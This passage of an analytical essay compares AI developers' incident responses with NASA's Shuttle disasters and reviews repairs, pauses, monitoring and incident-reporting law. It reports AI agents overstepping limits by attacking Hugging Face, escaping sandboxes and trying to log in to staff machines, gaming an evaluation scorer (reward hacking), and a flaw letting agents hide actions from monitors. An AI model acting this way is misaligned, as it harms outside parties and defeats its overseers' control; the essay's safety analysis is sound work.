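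By the four questions this was a good response, and it included a change to training as well as a new safeguard. But it did not protect the cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its large training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It published its account of the long-running model on July 20, the day staff connected its agents to that attack. (OpenAI has not identified the two models as the same one.)

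A reviewer should follow up on two details in that account. OpenAI judged everything the new monitor missed to be low-severity, including a model's failed attempts, without good reason, to log in to other employees' machines. The attempts were unlikely to cause much harm, but they were a small version of the boundary-crossing that caused so much trouble in July. OpenAI was also tuning the safeguards to interrupt people less often, which could mean fewer false alarms or a higher threshold for alarm. Rerunning the old failures after each adjustment would show which.

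### Why the agents attacked

The best evidence about the agents' motives comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers studied transcripts from about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

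In ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data as proof. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to work out the hidden data without exploiting the flaw. They kept going because they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the data, so the attack did not improve their scores.

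This is reward hacking, but the right fix depends on exactly what the agents were trying to do. If they had mainly been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the problem by keeping the answers secret. But they already had a way to produce the answers, so better secrecy would not have stopped them from trying to influence the score.

Impossible tasks made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

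(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Time may explain some of this difference, because agents stuck on hard tasks work longer and have more chances to find the board. OpenAI found that participation also rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed. Either way, the agents had been given work they could not finish and little reason to stop. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway, though a few refused.

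Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI for their investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they wrote that they had disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was misleading. These problems make individual anecdotes less reliable, but the agents' interest in the scorer appeared in a great deal of their reasoning and messages.

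The agreed scope also left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had already said an investigation should cover most of these. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among METR's questions whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. The public record on those questions still depends on OpenAI.

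### Repairs to containment and repairs to training

OpenAI named causes in its security, monitoring, training and handling of warnings. Its August reports describe a repair for each, some closer to completion than others.

| Stated cause | Repair | Evidence in the August reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach shared services that led outside the test | Stronger isolation and tighter network limits | Descriptions of controls, some still in progress |
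| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning in these tests | Required monitoring for tool-using training and tests of the more capable models | An estimate that it would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach |
| Training rewarded some cheating and out-of-bounds probing | Graders that judge how a model did a task, as well as the result | No before-and-after results |
| Some tasks were impossible | Rewards for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely | No before-and-after results |
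| Agents carried over habits from training in which they worked together | Training to distrust unauthorized instructions | No before-and-after results |
| Early warnings did not reach the right people | Rules on who must respond and who can stop a run | A new response protocol |

The containment repairs were urgent, and OpenAI was right to make them before it understood the training. Agents with a strong tendency to cheat do less damage if they cannot reach other people's computers. But containment leaves the tendency in place, and a later model may run somewhere less secure.

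OpenAI's evidence for a training cause is fairly good. Staff reviewed models' written reasoning and found examples of rewarded misbehavior. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. They also found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

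However, a rise during training could also occur because models become more capable as they train. They may succeed more often at probing their surroundings even if the rewards have not made them more inclined to try. Training the model again without the suspected rewards would separate these explanations, but OpenAI did not report doing so, just as it did not for GPT-4o or the goblins. It wrote only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

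Rewarding the model for stopping is the most promising change to training. In the earlier invented example of a coding test, an undetected cheat earned 1.0 and a detected one earned nothing after the penalty. An honest attempt at an impossible task also earns nothing, so cheating earns more on average unless reviewers catch every case. If correctly reporting that the task is broken earns 0.8, honesty earns more on average once reviewers catch more than 20 percent of cheats. But the developer has to know which tasks are broken, or the model may learn to give up on hard tasks that it could have solved. It is not easy to establish which of ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks are broken.

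In a test OpenAI created after the attack, using the system prompt and surrounding software from its products could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that customers were at much less risk than the July tests implied. But the model was the same, so the result measures how well the product's instructions and software suppress the behavior and isn't evidence that anyone has removed its cause in training.

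### The pauses

OpenAI stopped a good deal of work after July 20. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of any models derived from it.

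In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and concern that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused aspects of development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay Astra's release.

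This counts strongly against normalization. OpenAI had written down a condition for stopping and stopped when it thought a model might meet it, whereas Mulloy kept waiving his. OpenAI also accepted a delay and a substantial computing burden, estimating that its expanded monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

But the August pause is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats ambiguous warnings, because by then its agents had attacked another company and the news was public. OpenAI had not stopped any evaluations in response to the warnings of May and June, when the danger was less obvious. NASA also stopped flying to fix faults that clearly threatened the vehicle, but it came to accept the ambiguous ones.

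An incident in September was a better test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

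OpenAI has not described halting anything in response to the forbidden internet access in late May, but in September even limited access was enough for it to stop its most important training. Its threshold for alarm had clearly fallen, which is the best evidence in the record that the company had learned something.

| Question | May to mid-July | Late July to October |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for alarm | Forbidden internet access did not stop the work | Limited internet access stopped training of the most capable models |
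| Return of a closed cause | Agents regained access soon after the July repair | A model gained access again, through a different fault |
| Exposure during the inquiry | Training and tests continued, apart from a short interruption in July | Work stopped, then resumed before any published outside check of the repairs |
| Stops | On-call staff decided not to stop a run | OpenAI paused work several times and added a rule for severe alerts |

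The new rule for severe alerts may matter more than the pauses because it shifts the burden of proof. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden on the people who want to continue, rather than on those who want to stop, as it was before the Challenger launch. The responders of June 27 could not have met that standard, since they had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so a reviewer should watch which events OpenAI puts in that category.

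The second row of the table is harder to judge. In September a model again reached the internet when it should not have, but OpenAI had described some of its network restrictions as unfinished in its August report. This was therefore probably an incomplete repair rather than the return of a cause that OpenAI had declared closed. The agents that tested the defences during the pause still escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, so the August repairs had left serious gaps. OpenAI found those gaps by looking for them, which is a good sign.

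In its summary of the exercise, OpenAI said it had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or that agents could use only in view of the monitors. Many of these runs were originally required to have no internet access at all, and later reviews should use that requirement as the standard.

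In October, there was still no outside confirmation of OpenAI's fixes. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Press accounts of the restart describe repairs to security, monitoring and shutdown systems but report no measurement of whether the models now try to get out less often. OpenAI had therefore done much more to show that it could contain its models than that it had corrected their training.

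### Anthropic and the outside testers

Anthropic's incidents show why the two kinds of repair need separate answers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, which the company had disclosed on July 30, where Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic attributed the models' internet access to a configuration mistake in an outside organization's test environment. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

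The configuration mistake let the models in the first three incidents reach real systems. In the fourth, the access was intentional. In all four, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and took actions that nobody had authorized. Correcting the configuration was necessary, but the shared behavior suggests that Anthropic also needed to look at how it trained the models.

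Anthropic seems to have accepted this. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company planned to change the models themselves, as well as containment, monitoring and the rules for outside testers. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists stricter training controls among the measures.

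Anthropic's record on exposure is mixed. It paused testing, but announced the restart while its own review was still under way and an independent review by METR was only planned. Restarting may have been reasonable, because a developer that stops testing also stops learning what its models can do. Anthropic then had to rely on its new controls to contain the risk until investigators had finished.

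Anthropic's record on pausing work is also mixed. It had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back this commitment in February 2026, months before it disclosed the incidents. Although the company later chose to pause some work, dropping the commitment is a warning sign. A company can still make good decisions case by case about whether to stop, but without a prior commitment it can more easily talk itself out of stopping.

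*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Vaughan's theory would predict the opposite, as when NASA's labels for foam became more reassuring while foam kept falling. The commentary also reports that Anthropic failed to notice a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months, and had to revise an earlier risk rating once it did. A low rating from before the discovery was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

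Outside testers create a problem that no single developer can solve. If one contractor makes the same mistake in tests for several companies, each company may record an isolated accident and consider the matter closed once the contractor corrects it. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving the UK institute and Irregular, a company that runs security tests of AI models, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. That may well be true, but the incidents could still share a cause.

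The models' behavior may also have common causes across companies. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too. If developers train agents similarly, on tasks that reward persistence and sometimes cannot be solved honestly, we would expect similar faults at several companies. A shared register of incidents could help find common causes if it recorded the contractor, the test environment, the safeguards in use and the behavior, as well as what each company considered the cause.

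### Hindsight, detection and the number of incidents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act" on several warnings before July. The list of warnings looks damning partly because anyone compiling it already knows which events turned out to matter. OpenAI's chronology begins on April 20, when an agent first wrote an unexpected file to an internal service. It would be unfair to blame anyone for not treating that file as the start of an attack on another company.

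A fairer method is to count only what somebody noticed at the time, then ask what that person could reasonably have concluded. This excludes the April file but keeps the observations in late May and on June 27, when staff saw agents doing things that the tests prohibited. Staff could know that the isolation had failed without foreseeing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's August technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post is harsher and says that they "should have".

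Hindsight can also make a repair look better than it is. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach. But during the investigation, staff had improved a monitor's ability to recognize the kinds of behavior in this incident. If the current system benefited from that work, the estimate is weak evidence that it would catch other kinds of incidents. A better check would use new incidents of a different kind and count false alarms, since people may start to ignore a monitor that pages them every night.

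Better detection has a similar effect on the incident count. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, after a broad review of past behavior. That alarming number does not show that incidents were becoming more frequent. Suppose agents went out of bounds 50 times in the spring and the company detected 20 percent of the cases. It would record 10 incidents. If they did so only 25 times in the autumn but the company detected 80 percent, it would record 20 incidents, twice as many as in the spring, even though the actual number had halved. The cameras caused the same difficulty in the foam record.

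AI developers can correct for this more easily than NASA could, because they can run today's monitor on last spring's transcripts. OpenAI did something similar when it measured how misbehavior changed during a training run. If it used the same monitor on runs from before and after the August changes, with the same kinds of task and the same safeguards, it could tell whether its models had become less inclined to cheat. It would also need to report how many runs it checked.

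OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". Companies that publish little will look better for now, so judging developers by their number of reported incidents would punish candor and reward weak monitoring. It makes more sense to judge them by what they do when the next warning is ambiguous and stopping would be expensive.

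## Keeping a repair in place: why organizations patch and which reforms last

Most teams that get an ambiguous warning shortly before a deadline will patch the symptom and carry on. Researchers have found competent spacecraft engineers, nurses and factory managers doing much the same, for reasons that would also apply at an AI company.

### Near misses that feel like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager after reading that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Ratings for the near miss and the success were similar, but ratings for the failure differed significantly, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

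In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure was less likely, so they may not have learned anything that justified the extra risk. Asking a team how likely a failure is may therefore not reveal that its attitude has changed. A reviewer will learn more from the risks that the team has recently started to take.

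The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Researchers writing on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, distinguish "resilient" near misses, which people take as proof that the system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which people see as disasters that almost happened. People tend to take more risks after the resilient kind. The same event often fits either description. When OpenAI recorded that a model had tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines, it described a resilient near miss. If the record had also explained what stopped the model, and whether that obstacle was intentional, readers might have been more worried. An incident report should therefore describe what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

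Leaders also influence whether people record near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA catalogued near misses better and used them more when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the projects. Columbia flew during a period of low near-miss reporting. A fall in reported near misses may therefore mean people have stopped looking for them or no longer expect anyone to care.

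### Nurses who worked around the problem

People also patch because it's often part of doing a job well. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) studied how nurses dealt with things that went wrong during their shifts. According to a Psych Safety summary of the same title, they watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of which they had chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They also interviewed twelve nurses.

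They recorded 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Only 14 percent were errors. The rest were problems such as missing supplies, broken equipment, wrong information or several people needing the nurse at once.

Tucker and Edmondson call it "first-order problem solving" when workers get what they need to finish a task, and "second-order problem solving" when they also try to remove the cause of the problem. A nurse who runs out of clean sheets and takes some from the next ward is doing first-order problem solving. Her patient has a clean bed, but the next ward is now short of sheets, and whoever manages the linen supply doesn't know anything went wrong.

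Their explanation is uncomfortable because the causes are qualities that hospitals want. Nurses take personal responsibility for their patients, have little time to spare and pride themselves on coping without a manager's help. This makes them good at working around problems and unlikely to report them. An engineer who fixes a chatbot's strange answers at 2 a.m. by editing the prompt, without waking anyone, has the same qualities.

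A study of 26 nurses can't show how common workarounds are in other jobs, or even in most hospitals. But since the researchers mostly picked hospitals with good reputations, poor staff are an unlikely explanation for the workarounds. Edmondson (2004), in *Learning from failure in health care*, later wrote that few health care organizations learn systematically from their failures, especially small ones.

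### How firefighting crowds out repair

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why a company can get stuck in this pattern even if its managers understand the value of prevention. Applied to AI failures, their argument forms a loop:

```
more failures  →  more hours spent patching
      ↑                       ↓
more causes left  ←  fewer hours spent on repair
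```

An invented example shows how easily a team could slip into it. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week. Each unrepaired cause takes 2 hours of patching a week, removing a cause takes 40 hours, and updates to the product add one new cause a week. The team always patches first. If there are N causes, the number it can remove in a week is

(100 − 2N) / 40

With 30 causes, the team removes exactly one a week and just keeps up. With 28, it removes 1.1 a week, and the backlog disappears in a little over a year. With 32, it removes only 0.9 a week, so the backlog grows faster and faster until patching takes up all 100 hours after about 47 weeks.

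Suppose the team with 28 causes suspends repairs for four weeks to help with a launch, and ends the month with 32. The launch goes well, every complaint still gets a prompt patch, and nobody has an obvious reason to think suspending repairs was a mistake.

The team can escape by reserving time for repair, but that makes the product worse at first. If it sets aside 60 hours a week, it has only 40 left for patching, enough for 20 of its 32 causes, so the other 12 go unpatched. The backlog shrinks by half a cause a week, so the team needs 24 weeks before it can patch everything again. A manager who judged the policy after two months would probably cancel it. The team should leave only harmless faults unpatched, but someone will still complain about them.

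Repenning and Sterman found evidence for this kind of delay when they studied one company's attempts to improve two of its main processes. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, they conclude that success depended on how the delay between investment and reward interacted with managers' beliefs about why performance was poor. For example, managers who blame lazy workers push them to produce more. Output rises for a while because the workers skip improvement work, and this seems to prove the managers right.

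Preventing a failure also earns less credit than stopping one, which makes patching more attractive. Everyone can see who stayed up all night to stop a failure, but someone who prevented one has nothing to point to. An AI company could partly correct this by measuring how often the failure occurs with and without the repair. If changing the training reward cuts a failure from 14 percent of test conversations to 2 percent, the person who changed it can claim credit for the difference, even if no user ever saw the failure.

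### Vaughan's two conditions

These studies explain why individuals and teams patch, but not why nobody above them steps in. Vaughan found that two conditions at NASA, the culture of production and structural secrecy, helped the acceptance of risk continue for years.

In her account, NASA began with a purely technical culture. Political and budget decisions outside the agency turned it into a culture of production, in which technical standards had to coexist with bureaucratic rules and cost and schedule demands. NASA needed to meet its launch dates partly to secure its annual funding from Congress. People also believed that if they had followed every rule, they had done everything possible for safety. Under those conditions, continuing to launch looked like ordinary responsible work, and stopping to study a fault the vehicle seemed to tolerate needed a special reason.

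The kinds of faults that lead an AI company to delay a release are better evidence of a culture of production than deadlines alone, which every company has. If only dramatic failures delay releases, a reviewer should check how many requests to investigate ambiguous failures managers postponed, and why. Staffing is another good indicator, because NASA reduced its safety workforce while increasing its flight rate. Delaying a valuable release to study a fault that had not yet hurt anyone would be evidence against a culture of production.

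Structural secrecy is the way an organization's structure keeps people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels, was meant to be adversarial and was open to all. But its senior members relied on the project groups for their analysis, so each level mostly confirmed what the level below had concluded. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests to challenge an assessment, and its external safety panel, though independent, inspected only occasionally.

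To look for structural secrecy at an AI company, a reviewer can follow one warning from the person who first noticed the problem to the person who approved the release, and compare what each of them read. This comparison would have shown that Thiokol's 18 pages on the cold flight of January 1985 had shrunk to one by the top-level review. The reviewer can also check whether the safety staff can run the model themselves, choose what to test and read the original conversations. Structural secrecy can persist even when information is widely accessible. If 5,000 employees can read an incident channel but only the people working on a project understand the entries about it, senior managers still depend on those people's opinion.

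The two conditions need different remedies. A manager who has never heard of the problem needs better information, but one who understands it and has no room in the schedule for the delay needs more time.

### What NASA changed after Challenger

NASA made a serious effort to reform itself. Part Two of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), says NASA took 32 months to redesign and requalify the boosters and return to flight. A White House committee later put the cost of the recovery at $12 billion, including a new orbiter.

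The agency also reviewed every item on its list of critical parts, fixed what it could and built data systems to track anomalies over time. Engineers, who had attended only the lower levels of the Flight Readiness Review, could now take part at every level. Astronauts moved into management and signed the final authorization to launch. NASA moved control of the Shuttle program from Houston to headquarters in Washington, and managers responsible for the flawed decisions were transferred or retired early.

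NASA only partly carried out the most important organizational reform. The Rogers Commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority. Each space center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director and were funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee. A safety employee who wanted to stop a launch over an ambiguous fault might therefore have to oppose the people who funded their work.

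Other reforms worked for a time and then eroded. Funding rose after the accident but later fell, and by 2003 the Shuttle program had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade. NASA again cut safety staff and gave more responsibility for safety to contractors, and its trend analysis deteriorated. The International Space Station needed the Shuttle to deliver crews and parts on schedule. NASA had promised to treat the Shuttle as an experimental vehicle, but it kept planning as if the Shuttle would be ready on any date NASA chose.

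Successful flights made the cuts easier to defend. In September 2001 William Readdy, a senior NASA official, testified that the agency had reduced the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. He may have had good engineering reasons for this claim, but the flight record could not have confirmed it. The Shuttle completed 87 missions between its return to flight and the loss of Columbia. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Challenger, even all 87 are compatible with a risk of up to about 3.4 percent per flight.

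Vaughan thinks continuing pressure from outside NASA helped undo its reforms. The White House and Congress set the agency's budget and approved its goals, and their decisions kept recreating the conditions that the reforms were meant to change. She accepts that attention may also have faded after the Challenger accident and let old habits return, which is the usual explanation for this kind of decay. But annual reminders about Challenger would not have been enough to prevent it, because NASA also needed money for safety staff.

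Vaughan also warns that hindsight makes the reforms look worse than they were. Nobody can count the accidents they prevented. One repair, the new booster joint, clearly lasted, since no later Shuttle was lost to a joint failure. Supporters of the safety office had to win an argument for it every year, but nobody had to do that for the joint once NASA had built it into the boosters.

An AI repair is usually less durable than a redesigned joint, because the developer will train another model. A change to the reward can disappear when a new team revises the training recipe, and a filter can disappear when someone replaces the software around the model. The closest equivalent to the joint is probably an evaluation that automatically tests every new version for the old failure and blocks the launch if it finds it. Someone still has to keep the evaluation up to date, but removing it requires a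 decision that other people can see.

Making many reforms can also create false confidence. Many people at NASA believed the agency had changed so much since 1986 that Columbia could have nothing in common with Challenger. When a company responds to an incident with a list of 20 improvements, a reviewer should ask which of them would have prevented the incident.

### The remedy proposed after Columbia

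The Board recommended an independent technical authority with complete control over technical requirements. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also repeated the recommendation that the headquarters safety office have direct authority and its own resources.

This design addresses both of Vaughan's conditions. People who don't have to meet the schedule can insist on a standard without damaging their own project, and technical staff with their own budget can check an analysis instead of relying on the project's summary.

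NASA had trouble putting the Board's recommendation into practice. When the Board announced that it would recommend a new safety center, NASA began designing one before seeing the details. The published report showed that NASA had designed the wrong thing. Converting the center was controversial because what the Board wanted conflicted with people's ideas about who should be accountable for decisions and was hard to fit into the existing organization. NASA kept its new Engineering and Safety Center and started work on a separate technical authority.

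The worry about accountability was reasonable, because project managers who can no longer change a technical requirement may feel less responsible for whether it makes sense. The authority may also be too cautious, since it gets blamed for accidents but not for delays. But NASA had already lost two crews while leaving these decisions mostly to the projects.

Changing the culture was harder still. On December 16, 2003, NASA asked for bids from contractors to analyze its culture and remove whatever was harmful to safety. The initial deadline for bids was January 6. NASA wanted data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within 36 months. Vaughan pointed out that NASA was responding to criticism of its deadlines by imposing another deadline. The contractor's survey had a 40 percent response rate. The contractor's plan concentrated on training managers to listen and encouraging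 engineers to speak up, but left out schedule pressure and the distribution of power.

One of the Engineering and Safety Center's tasks was to check whether engineers had been right to judge recurring anomalies harmless, going back to the start of the Shuttle program. AI companies could easily copy this by giving a few people the time and authority to reopen old incident reports. The reviewers might begin with closed incidents that had recurred, or whose severity rating had been lowered without a new test.

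### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat behavior problems as reasons to stop a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It has since added tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance and delusions, which suggests that it has kept at least part of that promise.

The releases give mixed evidence. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant despite declines on some mental health tests, and for GPT-5.3 Instant it cited reassuring online experiments. This is fairly close to the situation in the promise, where testing gives a bad sign and live use gives a good one. OpenAI at least used the experiments to look for bad responses instead of counting thumbs-up ratings, and a small decline may not justify stopping a release. But it had committed to blocking launches on imperfect evidence, and it has not explained how large a decline would be enough to block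 one.

Better evidence came in September 2026, when Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. However, the decision followed the attack on Hugging Face, so the company may now stop launches over behavior that resembles a security threat but still be more lenient about behavior that harms users slowly. To find out, a reviewer would need a list of the behavior concerns that staff raised before each launch and what the company decided about them.

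In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, and they should state their assumptions clearly enough for others to challenge them. NASA's flight reviews were also supposed to make projects show that they were ready, but the reviews mostly ratified the projects' own analysis. Safety cases will have the same weakness unless someone independent can run tests, reject the argument and delay the training. If a model has already misbehaved, the developer should also have to explain the cause, or show that it can contain the model without knowing the cause.

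Anthropic committed that month to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could avoid the main problem with NASA's external panel, which visited too rarely. They might also notice habits that employees take for granted. Vaughan similarly proposed that outside sociologists and anthropologists study an organization continuously, with new ones replacing them every year before they adopt its way of thinking.

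But access doesn't give evaluators any power. Evaluators who can read everything but have to persuade a manager to act are in roughly the position of NASA's safety staff. A good agreement would let them choose which incidents to investigate, read the original transcripts, test the repaired model and publish their disagreements. The company also shouldn't be able to end the agreement quietly when their findings become inconvenient.

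Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026 shows how competition can undo a commitment. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, but a model is no less dangerous because a competitor has a similar one. The new condition also makes the decision depend on how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is, which outsiders can't easily check. Outside pressure also helped weaken NASA's standards, in its case through budgets it didn't control.

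### What the law requires after an incident

Laws could help by making every competitor meet the same standard. The European Union and California both require large AI developers to report serious incidents, but they ask for very different information about causes.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Companies can sign the Act's code of practice (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories should describe the harm, the chain of events and their response, and provide a root cause analysis. This analysis should cover the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of the safeguards. The code also mentions data on near misses. The first report is due within days, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

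This covers the cause of an incident, but perhaps not its cause in training. A developer could report that a user's prompt got around a filter, improve the filter and plausibly claim to have explained the incident. To find out why the model produced the answer at all, the authorities would have to ask about its training data and rewards.

The incident reports required by California's SB 53 (2025) mostly describe the event. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to identify a cause or show that a fix worked.

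The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualified, but the GPT-4o sycophancy update almost certainly would not have.

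SB 53 may do more to make reforms last. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their justification within 30 days. A company can still drop a promise to pause, but it has to do so openly and give a reason.

| Measure | What it asks about the cause | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch-blocking promise | Nothing, since it concerns whether to release | OpenAI, and outsiders to the extent that it publishes results |
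| Safety cases | Whatever the rules for an acceptable argument require | Depends on who reviews the argument |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the agreement lets them investigate | The evaluators |
| EU code of practice | A root cause analysis, which might stop at the prompt and the failed safeguard | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing in the incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services receives the report |

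Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires an outsider to confirm that a repaired model has stopped misbehaving. The EU code calls for independent evaluation in many cases, but mainly to assess a model's risks rather than to check whether a fix for an earlier incident worked. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to commission an audit. A simple improvement would be a second report several months after each incident, giving the failure rate before the fix, after it and in the newest model.

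### How far the comparison with the Shuttle holds

The Shuttle record is useful because investigators documented it thoroughly, but AI companies work under different conditions, some of them more favorable.

AI companies can reverse most releases, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. This makes it much more reasonable to release a model with a small known fault, provided someone monitors it. But a rollback can't undo what has already happened. Users may have acted on bad advice, agents may have broken into another company's systems, and a later model may have been trained on the faulty one's answers.

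Frequent updates also have mixed effects. Developers get far more practice than NASA, which flew only 113 Shuttle missions in almost 22 years, and they can test a repair within weeks. But they also have to preserve each repair through many more changes, because unlike the redesigned booster joint, which stayed the same from flight to flight, a model's behavior may shift with every update.

User feedback is fast and plentiful, but it is less trustworthy than the O-ring erosion that NASA's engineers measured, because it depends on what users like. Users may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, and some campaigned for GPT-4o's return.

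AI developers probably have a harder time understanding causes than NASA's engineers did. The engineers misunderstood important things about the joint, but they could take it apart, measure the gap and calculate the pressure. Developers often can't say which part of the training produced a failure, even when they can reproduce the failure at will. They are therefore more tempted to accept a plausible explanation or go straight to a patch.

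Estimating the risk of disaster is also difficult in both fields. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay comparing the Challenger decision with AI risk, responds to the objection that the Shuttle's engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers do not. It argues that the difference is one of degree, because nobody had run large statistical trials of the joint either, and risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgments. The essay holds that people should need less evidence to take a warning seriously if the possible disaster is very large.

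One objection is that anyone could then stop anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. The essay accepts that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny, but says the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer is fair for agents that break out of their tests, but much weaker for odd habits like the goblins. If a company treated every such habit as a potential catastrophe, its staff would soon ignore its alarms.

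Competition may be the largest difference between NASA and AI companies. NASA had no rival Shuttle program that could take its customers, and it still let its schedule influence its judgment. An AI company that delays a release may lose revenue, staff and users to a competitor within weeks. Competition doesn't only encourage haste, because competitors can expose each other's failures and businesses may prefer a supplier whose models work reliably. But buyers can reward a lasting repair only if they can tell it from a patch, and at present they mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them.
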